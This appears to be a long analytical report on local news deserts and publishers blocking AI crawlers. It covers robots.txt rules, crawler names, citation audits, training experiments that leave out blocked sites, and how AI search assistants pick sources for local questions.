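Cifliku and Heuer did not measure how much local information is offline. Most of the journalists had little experience with digital data, and some avoided data-heavy work, so some of what they could not find may have been online. But much of what they described, such as a conversation with a source who trusts them with sensitive information, would not be on any website.

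They also disagreed about how far to trust the official record. Many preferred to wait for annual police statistics, while two warned that these can contain errors. When a county loses its reporters, it loses the people most likely to notice such errors, and a chatbot that relies on the official page will repeat them.

### Effects on turnout and public borrowing

Rebuild Local News finds lower civic participation in counties with fewer journalists. Its index combines voter turnout with volunteering, charitable giving and other civic involvement. The fifth of counties with the fewest journalists per resident average 40 out of 100 on this index, compared with 58 for the fifth with the most. Counties with no outlet in Medill's count and less than one journalist equivalent per 100,000 residents average 23. Because turnout is only one component, these scores do not show how much lower turnout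 itself is.

It also estimates that borrowing costs for local governments are about 17 percent above average in states with fewer local journalists. It includes these higher costs in its estimate of $1.1 billion or more a year in financial harm to communities nationwide.

Both findings compare different places, so neither shows that losing reporters caused the difference. News deserts are poorer than the rest of the country, and 20.5 percent of their adults have a bachelor's degree, compared with 36.2 percent nationally. Poverty alone could put a newspaper out of business, keep people from voting and make lenders wary. A lack of interest in local affairs could also cause newspapers to close, rather than the reverse, since it gives people less reason to buy them. The borrowing estimate also compares whole states, and a state with few journalists overall can contain counties with good newspapers.

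Rebuild Local News mentions a statistical control only for the finding on loneliness. Danny Hayes and Anusha Trivedi, political scientists at George Washington University, found in a working paper that people in states with weaker local news are lonelier, even after accounting for how rural the states are. Other factors, such as income, could still explain the link.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by tracking the interest rates that Saline or Hamilton County pays after June 2026 and comparing them with rates in similar counties that kept their only newspaper. If the rates had moved together before June and diverged afterwards, the closure would be a more likely cause. The Paddock closures suit this design because one company shut 13 papers at once, so the timing probably had little to do with events in any single county. But Paddock kept seven other papers, and it may have chosen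 to close those in the places with the weakest economies.

### Testing a model before and after a closure

The same design could show whether a newspaper closure makes chatbots' answers about a county worse. Neither the county benchmark by Gao and colleagues nor the 2026 tests on France, Nigeria and city neighbourhoods compare places before and after a closure.

Researchers could ask a model about events in Saline County from before and after June 2026, and do the same for a county that kept its newspaper. The model would need web search for the later events. Researchers would again struggle to find questions for the county without a newspaper. The few drawn from news articles might be mostly about crime, and the model could do well on those. Questions drawn from board minutes would test a record that survives the newspaper's closure, so accuracy might hardly change.

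Neither method would produce a question about something like the unclaimed clinic grant. To write one, researchers would have to send their own people to the meetings and keep the notes off the web until they had tested the model.

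## Publishers that block AI crawlers

A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers still has reporters and publishes stories that people can read, unlike one that has closed. The effect on chatbots is harder to predict because it depends on which crawlers the publisher tries to block, whether their operators comply, and how many other sites carry the same facts.

### Rules in a text file

A crawler normally sends a name, its user agent, with every request for a page. Since 1994 website owners have used these names to write rules in robots.txt, a plain text file at a standard address on the site. If the weekly that broke the clinic story wanted to stay out of OpenAI's training data but remain in ChatGPT's search results, its file could look like this:

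```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

GPTBot gathers OpenAI's training data, and the slash stands for the whole site. OAI-SearchBot supplies live search in ChatGPT. The asterisk covers every crawler the file doesn't name, so those may read everything except the subscribers' folder. Blocking one of OpenAI's crawlers does not block the other, as Search Engine Journal, a trade site on search marketing, points out. An editor therefore has to know a fair number of names:

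| Name in robots.txt | Operator | Collects pages for |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training |
| Google-Extended | Google | Training Gemini |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | A public archive that many developers train on |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Search in ChatGPT |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Search in Perplexity |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Answering one user's question |
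| Googlebot | Google | Google Search and the AI answers built on it |

Googlebot causes the most trouble because Google uses the same crawl for ordinary search and for AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Publishers can refuse Google-Extended with little downside, but that does not keep them out of AI Overviews. *The New Readers* (ElBermawy, 2026), a study by Goodie, a company that tracks how AI assistants cite its clients, says publishers can refuse AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search altogether. Few weeklies could afford to leave.

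Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) point out in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that a chatbot company may also train on its users' conversations. If a site bars GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, ChatGPT can retrieve an article when a user asks about it, and the article's text can then enter the training data as part of the conversation.

### When the file is not enough

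Robots.txt cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed its rules. But the rules may not apply when ChatGPT fetches a page for a user. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports that the bot that makes these fetches is reaching sites that disallow it, and OpenAI's documentation allows for this.

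Local News Matters, the Bay City News Foundation's site covering the San Francisco Bay Area, described a similar problem in November 2026. Nakashima wrote in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (2026) that AI bots had ignored the site's file and that the newsroom then found a way to block them.

Small newsrooms often can't see this traffic. Google Analytics, which the foundation uses to measure its audience, relies on a script that runs in the visitor's browser. It doesn't record scrapers that take a page's code without running its scripts, so an editor with only these analytics can't tell whether the site's robots.txt is keeping them out. Bay City News Labs, the foundation's technology project, planned to monitor requests at its hosting service, where all of them appear, and to set rules with the publishing platform Newspack and with Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between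 many websites and their visitors.

A publisher can enforce the requests in its robots.txt file by setting its server to return an error, instead of the article, to any crawler that identifies itself by an unwanted name. Cloudflare's *Helping protect journalists and local news from AI crawlers with Project Galileo* describes controls that let a newspaper admit or refuse each crawler separately, so it can, for instance, refuse scrapers but admit search crawlers that send it readers. Deck reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (2026) that the magazine publisher People Inc. went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000 when it began refusing bots by default at the start of 2026.

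Blocking a crawler by name works only if it gives its real name. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of running undeclared crawlers that posed as ordinary browsers, which Perplexity disputes. Pachal (2026) argues in *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI* that even publishers with ample resources cannot keep every AI crawler out. The article uses figures from TollBit, which sells a system for charging crawlers and would benefit if blocking looked hopeless.

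In late September 2026, more than 300 media representatives lobbied Congress for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require anyone who uses bots to visit websites to disclose who they are and why they are collecting data. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, object that reporters also scrape websites. For an investigation published in 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* used scraping to analyse more than 31,000 financial disclosures from 12,000 senior officials, and found that nearly a quarter of federal officials traded stock in industries their agencies regulated. The bill would not ban such work, but how much it hindered journalism would depend on how many sites blocked bots that identified themselves as a newspaper's. An agency under investigation would have a motive to block them.

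### Who blocks

OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. By the end of that year, 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking it, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, which looked at 15 sites in each country.

Reliable outlets block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined 4,079 websites. Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources, had given 3,369 of them high marks for credibility and factual reporting and classed the other 710 as questionable or conspiracy sources. The researchers downloaded each site's robots.txt from seven locations around the world and searched it for the names of 63 AI crawlers.

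Of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites with one. About a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid file, and including them lowers the share of misinformation sites that barred a crawler to just under 7 percent.

Archived copies of the files show that 23 percent of reputable sites had such a ban in September 2023, 50 percent in January 2024 and nearly 60 percent in May 2025. The share of misinformation sites with one rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent over the same period. Some publishers evidently follow the news about crawlers. In July 2024, a month after reports that PerplexityBot was disregarding robots.txt, 26 reputable sites went from partly restricting it to banning it completely. Three regional newspaper sites in Arkansas and Tennessee had the longest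 lists, with 54 crawlers each, so the practice isn't confined to national titles.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found much the same gap among 3,668 news outlets in 2025. Among outlets with high factual reporting, 55.4 percent banned OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 8.4 percent of those with mixed factual reporting and 3.7 percent of those with low. But they also took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the two samples probably share many sites, and the results are only partly independent.

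Size could explain some of the gap, since reliable outlets tend to be larger and popular websites of every kind block more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2 percent of the thousand most visited sites in the world banned GPTBot, compared with 10.6 percent of the top million. A large publisher has lawyers and web staff to think about crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity of the blocking sites in their two groups. The groups matched within roughly the 10,000 most popular websites but diverged below that, so the researchers concluded that popularity alone does not account for the difference.

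They are probably right, but they had little data because only 45 misinformation sites blocked anything. Of the 14 misinformation sites they could examine among the 10,000 most popular sites, four completely barred at least one AI crawler. That is 29 percent, about three times the rate for misinformation sites overall, so size seems to matter within this group. Neither paper estimates the effect of reliability with size held constant.

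One company can set the rules for dozens of titles, which further complicates the counts. In May 2026 Dow Jones switched all its consumer news sites, including *The Wall Street Journal*, to a policy of blocking every bot it has not approved. The *Journal* lists more than 60 exceptions, including three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the *Journal*'s parent company, News Corp. About 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now block bots by default, and many of them belong to News Corp. Deck reports that some publishers do this partly for leverage in licensing deals, and others to reduce the load on their servers. Across a sample of more than 5,000 websites, 34 percent of recent page views came from bots, and about 29 percent of those bots were related to AI.

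Neither research team specifically tried to sample small weeklies, where one person may write the stories and run the website. Known Agents, the analytics company behind Deck's figures, tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them. A weekly with no technical staff is unlikely to restrict more unless its web host or owner sets the rules.

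These blocks appear to have changed what ends up in public training data, although the evidence is indirect. In the *Infini-News* count, monthly volume peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and dropped from 2023 onwards, which may reflect the wave of new rules against CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned set of English pages from Common Crawl. They did not separate the effect of blocking from other changes in what Common Crawl visited. However, the proportion of material that an automatic rater judged educational rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

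### Training models without the blocked sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zürich trained models with and without the blocked sites to test whether models know less without them.

Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb rated as educational. FineWeb is drawn from Common Crawl, which follows a site's robots.txt at the time of each visit, so a newspaper that began blocking in 2024 can still have pages in the archive from 2019. The researchers therefore removed every page from sites whose robots.txt barred AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8 percent of the text, and news, science and health sites were among the largest losses. To simulate the whole news industry opting out, they made a third version that also excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not those publishers blocked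 AI crawlers. This removed about another 4 percent.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version, using 100 billion tokens of text, and gave each model ten standard tests. The tests cover school science, common-sense reasoning, choosing the right ending for a passage and similar skills.

| Training text | Average over ten general tests | Quiz on *New York Times* articles |
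|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| Without opted-out sites or 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 27.3 |

The models' average scores are practically identical, but their scores on single tests differed much more. On a test that asks which person or thing a pronoun refers to, the model trained without the opted-out sites scored 5.3 points higher than the model trained on everything. Removing text is unlikely to improve a model's handling of pronouns, so differences of that size probably come from chance, and a difference of a few tenths of a point in the average is meaningless.

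On a separate set of factual questions, scores did not drop for facts that change over time or for political claims, where newspapers should help most, even without the news publishers. Scores did drop for facts from tables and lists and for statements altered to mislead. The clearest loss was in medicine. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues restored blocked medical sites late in the training of a compliant model, and its score on questions from biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0.

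The researchers credit republished copies for the stability on news. To check, they searched both the full and the filtered text for runs of fifty tokens that also occur in *New York Times* pages. They found matches in 0.354 percent of documents before filtering and 0.267 percent after, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained even though the filter had removed the newspaper's own site and all the other blocked sites. Many of the matches they read were republished articles.

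This is good evidence about general knowledge, and it covers the worst case, in which every large publisher opts out. It does not easily extend to the local news a county depends on.

The models were very small by current standards. If Smith and colleagues are right about how models store facts, small models lose their rarest facts first, and a model of 1.5 billion parameters would probably fail to recall a county board's vote after training on any of the three versions. Fan and colleagues interpret the fall from 28.9 to 27.5 on the *Times* quiz, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on details from its articles, as a loss of specific knowledge. But if each question had four options, guessing would score about 25, and with 1,000 questions chance alone can easily move a score by more than a point. A model that got all the blocked text back for the last tenth of its training scored 26.9,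 lower than the one that never saw it. Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from another developer and has several times as many parameters, scored 36.4. Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger models would lose more.

The ten general tests also contain few facts that only a local reporter could have recorded. FineWeb-Edu's filter favours educational text, so it has probably already discarded most reports of county meetings. The list of 1,158 publishers leaves out many small ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that smaller publishers may make up for the large ones that have opted out, so the experiment depends on those smaller publishers staying open and allowing crawlers.

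The most important limit is that other people had already quoted, summarised and republished the stories that Fan and colleagues removed, and the third model learned from that text. If the 1,158 newsrooms had never existed, most of that text would not exist either. The result therefore applies to publishers that withhold their work, and cannot show what happens when publishers close.

Even among withheld articles, the number of copies varies widely. Hundreds of sites may repeat a *Times* investigation, but the finance director's remark about the unclaimed grant might appear only in the weekly's story and the regional daily's reprint. If both papers block crawlers, a model could not learn it from another source. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with a larger model, a training set that keeps local news, and the questions Gao and colleagues wrote about 526 counties.

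### Whether assistants still cite blocked sites

Training is only part of the issue, because AI assistants rely on retrieval to answer most questions about recent events. Three companies have studied whether assistants still cite publishers that block their crawlers, and reached different conclusions. All three sell online visibility services, so they benefit when publishers find the subject confusing and important.

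BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* concludes that blocking makes little difference. BuzzStream analyzed 4 million citations that ChatGPT and three Google services gave in response to 3,600 prompts about ten industries. Among 50 leading news sites, it found that about 70 percent of ChatGPT's citations went to sites that block the crawlers ChatGPT uses for search and for fetching pages.

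BuzzStream reports in *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* that 71 percent of top news sites barred retrieval crawlers and that about 70 percent of ChatGPT's citations went to blocking sites. The two shares would be about equal if ChatGPT ignored blocks, so the match supports BuzzStream's conclusion, though a few heavily cited sites could produce it by chance. BuzzStream also gives exactly the same count, 5,362 citations, for sites that block OpenAI's training crawler and for sites that block Google's, which suggests that somebody copied one line of the table into another.

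Goodie reaches the opposite conclusion for some assistants. ElBermawy's study covers 31 million citations between October 2025 and July 2026 and the robots.txt files of 105 American and British publishers. *The New York Times* bars all 13 major AI crawlers. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it and Claude cited it once, but xAI's Grok cited it 37,642 times, Google's AI Overviews 8,007 times and Perplexity 4,303 times. xAI publishes no crawler name for Grok, so publishers have no name to list in robots.txt. In ElBermawy's reading, blocks work only against companies that honour them.

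The zeros all concern one newspaper, which is suing OpenAI. OpenAI may keep it out of ChatGPT's answers for legal reasons, regardless of what its robots.txt allows. That would not explain its absence from Gemini and Claude, where compliance with robots.txt seems the better explanation.

One case in Goodie's data may also help reconcile the two audits. The Associated Press bars every OpenAI crawler, yet 80 percent of its citations come from ChatGPT, because OpenAI receives its stories directly under a licence signed in 2023. BuzzStream counts ChatGPT citations to blocking sites as evidence that blocks fail, but some of those citations may be to publishers that OpenAI pays, and BuzzStream's figures do not separate them.

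The two companies also measured at different times, and ChatGPT's choice of sources can change abruptly. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers fell by as much as 90 percent while the same publishers' Google rankings held steady. Audits done before and after such a drop would give different results even if nobody had changed a robots.txt file.

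A third company, Five Blocks, studied 44 news sites and their visibility across eight AI engines. Its founder, Sam Michelson, presents the findings in *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions*, published in Editor and Publisher. He argues that blocking rules don't always have the results publishers expect, and that they can affect which other sources replace a publisher's journalism when it is missing. His view is compatible with both of the other audits.

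In an earlier test by researchers with nothing to sell, some chatbots retrieved information from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March 2025 as *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*. Five of the eight chatbots had publicly named crawlers, which publishers could try to block. The test is now well over a year old, and all the companies have since changed their models.

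Based on the audits, blocks probably reduce citations from some assistants, particularly Gemini and Claude, but probably don't work against Grok or AI Overviews. The evidence for ChatGPT conflicts. None of the companies that ran the audits looked at local papers. In Goodie's audit, *Forbes* was the most cited news source, with a third of all news citations, mostly for topics like insurance and business software. Such prompts are weak evidence of what happens when someone asks about a county clinic.

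### How a blocked story still gets through

Even if the weekly blocks every AI crawler it knows of, its story about the clinic can still reach a chatbot's answer in several ways, each of which preserves a different amount of the story.

Copies preserve the most of the original article. The regional daily's reprint keeps all of it, while the television station's six sentences would include the vote but might leave out the grant.

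If a weekly newspaper blocks AI crawlers but still admits Googlebot, Google's search index holds each story's headline, address and a short extract. BuzzStream's educated guess is that assistants sometimes answer from these alone, without requesting the page, so robots.txt rules against AI crawlers have no effect. A headline such as "Board votes 5–2 to close clinic" would answer the most likely question, but a finance director's remark several paragraphs down would not fit in the extract. Answering without requesting the page would also explain why some citations point to pages that don't contain the words the assistant attributes to them.

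Older crawls can supply the clinic's history but can't cover a vote from October 2026. They contain a lot of material from sites that now object. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that under 5 percent of reputable news sites barred CCBot in September 2023 and 48 percent did in May 2025, so Common Crawl collected most news sites freely for years. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20 percent of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu came from pages that site owners had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. A new robots.txt rule keeps CCBot away from future stories but doesn't affect copies that developers have already downloaded.

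*The Atlantic* and Common Crawl disagree over paywalled articles in Common Crawl's archive. Both could be right, depending on what "paywalled" means. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor, then use a script to hide it from non-subscribers. A crawler that saves the page without running the script gets the full text without breaking into anything. To prevent this, a publisher has to withhold the text on the server until the reader logs in or bar Common Crawl's CCBot, since a paywall does not add a rule to robots.txt.

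Some AI companies may also buy articles that publishers block them from collecting. According to *News companies are doubling down to fight against AI Web scrapers*, published by INMA, a trade association for news publishers, and based on reporting by Press Gazette, blocking has encouraged third-party scrapers that boast of getting through paywalls and supply AI companies with articles for answering live news questions. Publishers would have difficulty detecting this because the AI company's own crawler never visits their sites.

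Some publishers also block organisations that preserve their work. In May 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limit access by the Internet Archive, the non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. Many of them belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper owners. Techdirt, a technology blog that reported the count, attributes the trend to publishers' fear that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive instead.

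A paper that blocks the Archive loses little while it stays in business, because it keeps its own back issues and can change its rules at any time. If it closes and its website goes offline, a copy saved in the Archive may be the only public record of a story that nobody republished. If the weekly had blocked the Archive as well as the crawlers, its account of the unclaimed grant would disappear with its website.

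## How AI assistants choose sources for local questions

Even if a weekly newspaper admits every crawler and puts no paywall in front of its story about a local clinic, ChatGPT may answer a resident's question about the clinic without using anything from the paper. An assistant writes its answer from a handful of pages, and a small outlet can be left out at each step of narrowing the web down to those pages.

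### From the question to the answer

An assistant has to search the web before it can choose sources. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025 on LMArena, a website where people compare models. The logs show no web page visits for 34 percent of answers from Google's Gemini models, 24 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2 percent from Perplexity's Sonar models. The OpenAI figure may be too high, because its logs seem to leave out some of the pages its models read.

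Chatbots answer news questions less accurately when they skip the search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories from the same day. With search on, four of the six got more than 90 percent right. Switching it off lowered the chatbots' scores by 31 to 46 points on the questions about the US and Canada.

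Next, the assistant turns the question into search terms. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a request for good restaurants nearby can become "top restaurants San Francisco" if the user's internet address points there. For the question about a flu shot, ChatGPT would have to guess the county the same way. OpenAI warns that a network's location can distort the estimate. If a rural provider's traffic joins the internet in a city sixty miles away, ChatGPT may search for flu shots in that city and find nothing from the weekly.

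ChatGPT can also attach restrictions to its search terms. *ChatGPT new search language*, one consultant's analysis of ChatGPT's search calls, describes lines that contain the search terms, a number and sometimes a website address. The consultant interprets the number as a maximum age in days, and it was 30 for every brand search in the commercial questions. If ChatGPT applied the same limit to a question asked in December about the clinic, it would exclude the weekly's October 14 story but could still find a notice the county had posted the week before. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* reports that ChatGPT now confines some searches to sites it already favours, and suggests that this reduces spam. Those sites are unlikely to include a county weekly. Both accounts come from people who study ChatGPT from outside, and OpenAI changes the system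 often.

A search engine can return only pages in its index. OpenAI says a site is eligible for ChatGPT's results only if it allows the crawler OAI-SearchBot and its hosting company accepts traffic from OpenAI's addresses. If the host blocks unfamiliar bots by default, a weekly newspaper can disappear from the results without its editor having chosen to block the crawler.

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 percent of them, the search had found nothing relevant or too little to answer from. These failures clustered around very local details, such as incidents in villages or remarks by people the English-language media had barely covered. Every chatbot did worst on questions from BBC Hindi, answering 79 percent correctly on average, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other five services. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia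 more often than any Hindi news outlet for these questions. The test may exaggerate the gap, because all the questions were sent from servers in the United States. BBC Hindi also runs more local stories than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on local stories in every region.

Ranking comes next, and reporting from the scene does not guarantee a high place. The *Manchester Evening News* had 28 journalists covering the 2025 attack on Heaton Park Synagogue, but its editor, Sarah Lester, says its coverage appeared on page eight of Google (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism*). This is a single example, from an editor arguing that Google and the BBC are squeezing local publishers. At ten results a page, page eight starts at the 71st result. In the logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, the typical answer drew on two web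 pages for GPT-4o, four for Gemini and ten for Sonar.

The pages near the top tend to come from the same few publishers. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. Only 9 percent went to news sources, and most of those went to a few outlets.

Assistants usually read the pages they find correctly. Misreading the right source caused only 3.3 percent of the errors in the BBC test. In 32.7 percent, the chatbot had found a page on the same topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, but chatbots answered from English-language maritime reports that put it at 10 to 12 percent. Similarly, a question about the clinic could lead an assistant to last year's story about a proposal to shorten its opening hours.

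When an assistant can't open a page, it can often find the same facts on other sites. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited it, but they still answered 85.0 and 90.4 percent of the questions correctly because other outlets had the same facts. *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, by the British think tank IPPR, describes a test of 100 news queries in which the BBC did not appear in any of ChatGPT's answers. Few readers would notice the absence, because so many outlets cover the same events. By contrast, the weekly's report of the unclaimed grant had only one possible substitute, the regional daily's reprint.

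The assistant then writes the answer, and multiple-choice scores overstate how accurate it is. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from a single day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9 percent to about 70. Accuracy fell further when the question contained a mistake. On 100 questions in which the researchers had altered one fact, four chatbots that normally scored 88 to 96 percent scored between 19 percent (GPT-5) and 70 percent (Grok 4). GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. A resident who has heard a rumour might ask where patients have been going since the local clinic closed, when it is open until the end of the year. An assistant can check a false detail about a famous event against hundreds of pages, but only a few pages mention the clinic.

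Finally, the assistant chooses which pages to cite. Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four, and Gemini gave no clickable source in 92 percent of its answers. These figures are from early 2025, and they still change with each new model, which can remove links to small papers. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on March 4, 2026, the number of websites cited per answer fell by a fifth, according to Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT Search*.

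### Domestic news in Latin America

Kerche and colleagues put the same questions to AI assistants and ordinary search engines to compare what they returned. They chose events from GDELT, the news database that Li and Shi also used, taking up to 200 of the most-mentioned and 200 of the least-mentioned events in each of nine countries, all with at least five mentions. One of the researchers then removed events that did not really concern the country, which left 1,901 of 3,600.

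A language model wrote a question about each event, such as where a truck robbery on the Mexico–Puebla highway took place. The researchers sent the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo and to four language models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar. They varied the language (English or the country's own) and the user's location (the country or the United States). The 49,207 requests returned pages from 8,834 domains.

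When users searched from the country where an event took place, in that country's language, an average of 41.3 percent of the news outlets in each search engine answer were based there. For the language models, the average was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower.

The second measure, the effective number of outlets, captures how often the same outlets recur from one answer to the next:

C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| × |Sⱼ|), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

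N = 1 / C

n is the number of answers with at least one news outlet, and Sᵢ is the set of outlets in answer i. C is the average probability of picking the same outlet twice when you pick one at random from each of two different answers. N is the number of equally used outlets that would produce this much overlap.

Suppose three answers cite the outlets {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. Any two share only A, so each pair has an overlap of 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25. The average is also 0.25, and the effective number is 4. If all three cited {A, B}, each pair would have an overlap of 2 / 4 = 0.5 and the effective number would be 2. Adding a fourth answer that cites {A, E} to the original three would raise the number of outlets to five but leave the effective number at 4, because A still appears in every answer.

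The results for local users were:

| System | Effective outlets within a country | Effective outlets across all countries | Domestic share compared with the average search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 53.6 | 156.2 | – |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 142.5 | – |
| Google | 24.3 | 76.5 | – |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 147.5 | −9.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 127.6 | −9.2 points |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 46.9 | −11.6 points |
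| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 33.9 | −3.6 points |

Grok and Claude are exceptions to the finding that language models use fewer outlets. Both drew on a wider range than Google did for local users, and Grok's range was close to Yahoo's. But more outlets did not mean more domestic ones. Grok's domestic share was 9.5 points below that of the average search engine, while GPT-4o mini, which had the narrowest range, had the smallest shortfall. GPT-4o mini seems to have used a few large domestic outlets repeatedly, which would do little for a small paper. Its range may also look narrower than it was, because the researchers could see only the pages it cited but counted every page the other models retrieved.

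Some of the foreign sources were reasonable choices. Of the 1,901 events, 771 involved more than one country. The published examples under Venezuela include a Texas judge's ruling on deportations, for which American outlets would be the local press. One example under Mexico is about weekend events in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest. Such cases lower the domestic share for every system, so they affect the 41.3 percent figure more than the comparison between search engines and language models.

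Domestic news is also a much broader category than local news. A national daily in São Paulo counts as domestic for a story from a village in the Amazon, and the five-mention requirement excluded events that only one paper reported. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about papers like the weekly.

The choice of models is a further reason for caution. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were small, cheap models from 2024, and Sonar ran with the setting that gives it the least text from the web. Newer models may choose sources differently. Suzgun and colleagues tested more recent models and still found a weakness on local stories, but they measured accuracy and did not count domestic outlets.

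### Council websites in Britain

Searchable's test of British towns is closer to the clinic question. Waugh reports that the company put 20 questions about each town to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The questions covered crime, planning, roads, council decisions, sport and other subjects. There were 10,000 combinations of town, question and AI tool, and Searchable ran 30,000 prompts in total, which suggests that it ran each combination three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations, about eight per answer, to some 10,000 websites.

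Police websites appeared in 95.9 percent of answers about crime. Wales Online was the only local title among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most, and it ranked 18th, behind several national papers, Wikipedia and Facebook.

ChatGPT used official sources for 81.3 percent of questions and local news for 0.9 percent. The same research also gives local newspapers a share of 21.2 percent and national ones 18.8 percent. The 21.2 percent is probably a share of ChatGPT's citations to news sites alone, because local papers can't have received a fifth of all its citations if it used local news for so few questions. Local papers would then have received about a fifth of a very small number of citations.

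Alternatively, the 81.3 and 0.9 percent figures may apply only to questions about council decisions, since Waugh gives them in a sentence about council updates. If so, local papers could do much better on sport or events. Under either interpretation, the clinic vote would be one of the worst subjects for the weekly.

Searchable, which sells visibility services, chose the questions. The figures Waugh reports also don't show whether a local story existed for each question. ChatGPT may have passed over a good report, or the town may have had no reporter to write one.

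The balance can shift from official sources to news coverage where fresh reporting is plentiful. MHP Group (2026), a public relations firm that also sells advice on AI visibility, tracked answers about politics for seven days and found that about 80 percent of citations went to "earned media", the industry's term for unpaid coverage. The firm concluded that official sources "tend to lag". Dozens of journalists may write about a minister's resignation within the hour, but a planning decision may appear only on the council's website.

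### Are official pages good enough?

Assistants have good reason to use official pages. The minutes are the formal record of the clinic vote, so a reader could use them to catch a mistake in the weekly's story. Official pages are also usually free and rarely block crawlers. For bin collections or the deadline for objecting to a building, a newspaper would only be copying the council, so using the council's page removes a chance of error.

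The council writes its own pages and rarely reports its own failures. A resident who asks an assistant why the clinic is closing might be correctly told that it runs a deficit, but would have no reason to suspect that a grant could have covered half of that deficit.

Checking an answer against the official page doesn't solve this. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes an assistant that uses the British government's website to answer questions. Its developers test whether answers strictly follow the retrieved pages and whether every fact matches the site. These tests make sense for questions about passports or tax, but a county assistant could pass them and still leave out the grant every time.

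When a resident asks "Is the clinic closing?", an AI assistant could use both official pages and news reports. If the resident then asks why, the assistant may have only the sources it retrieved for the first question.

### What developers could change

Kerche and colleagues tested the effect of location by sending the same local-language questions from the United States and from the country concerned. When the user was in the United States, Grok's share of domestic sources was 2.1 points above the average search engine's, and GPT-4o mini's was level with it. When the user was in the country itself, their shares were 9.5 and 3.6 points below the search engine average, probably because search engines adjusted their results to the user's location more than these assistants did. Perplexity did not appear to use the location at all. OpenAI suggests that people include their town or postal code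 in the question if local results show the wrong area, but this helps only those who notice the error.

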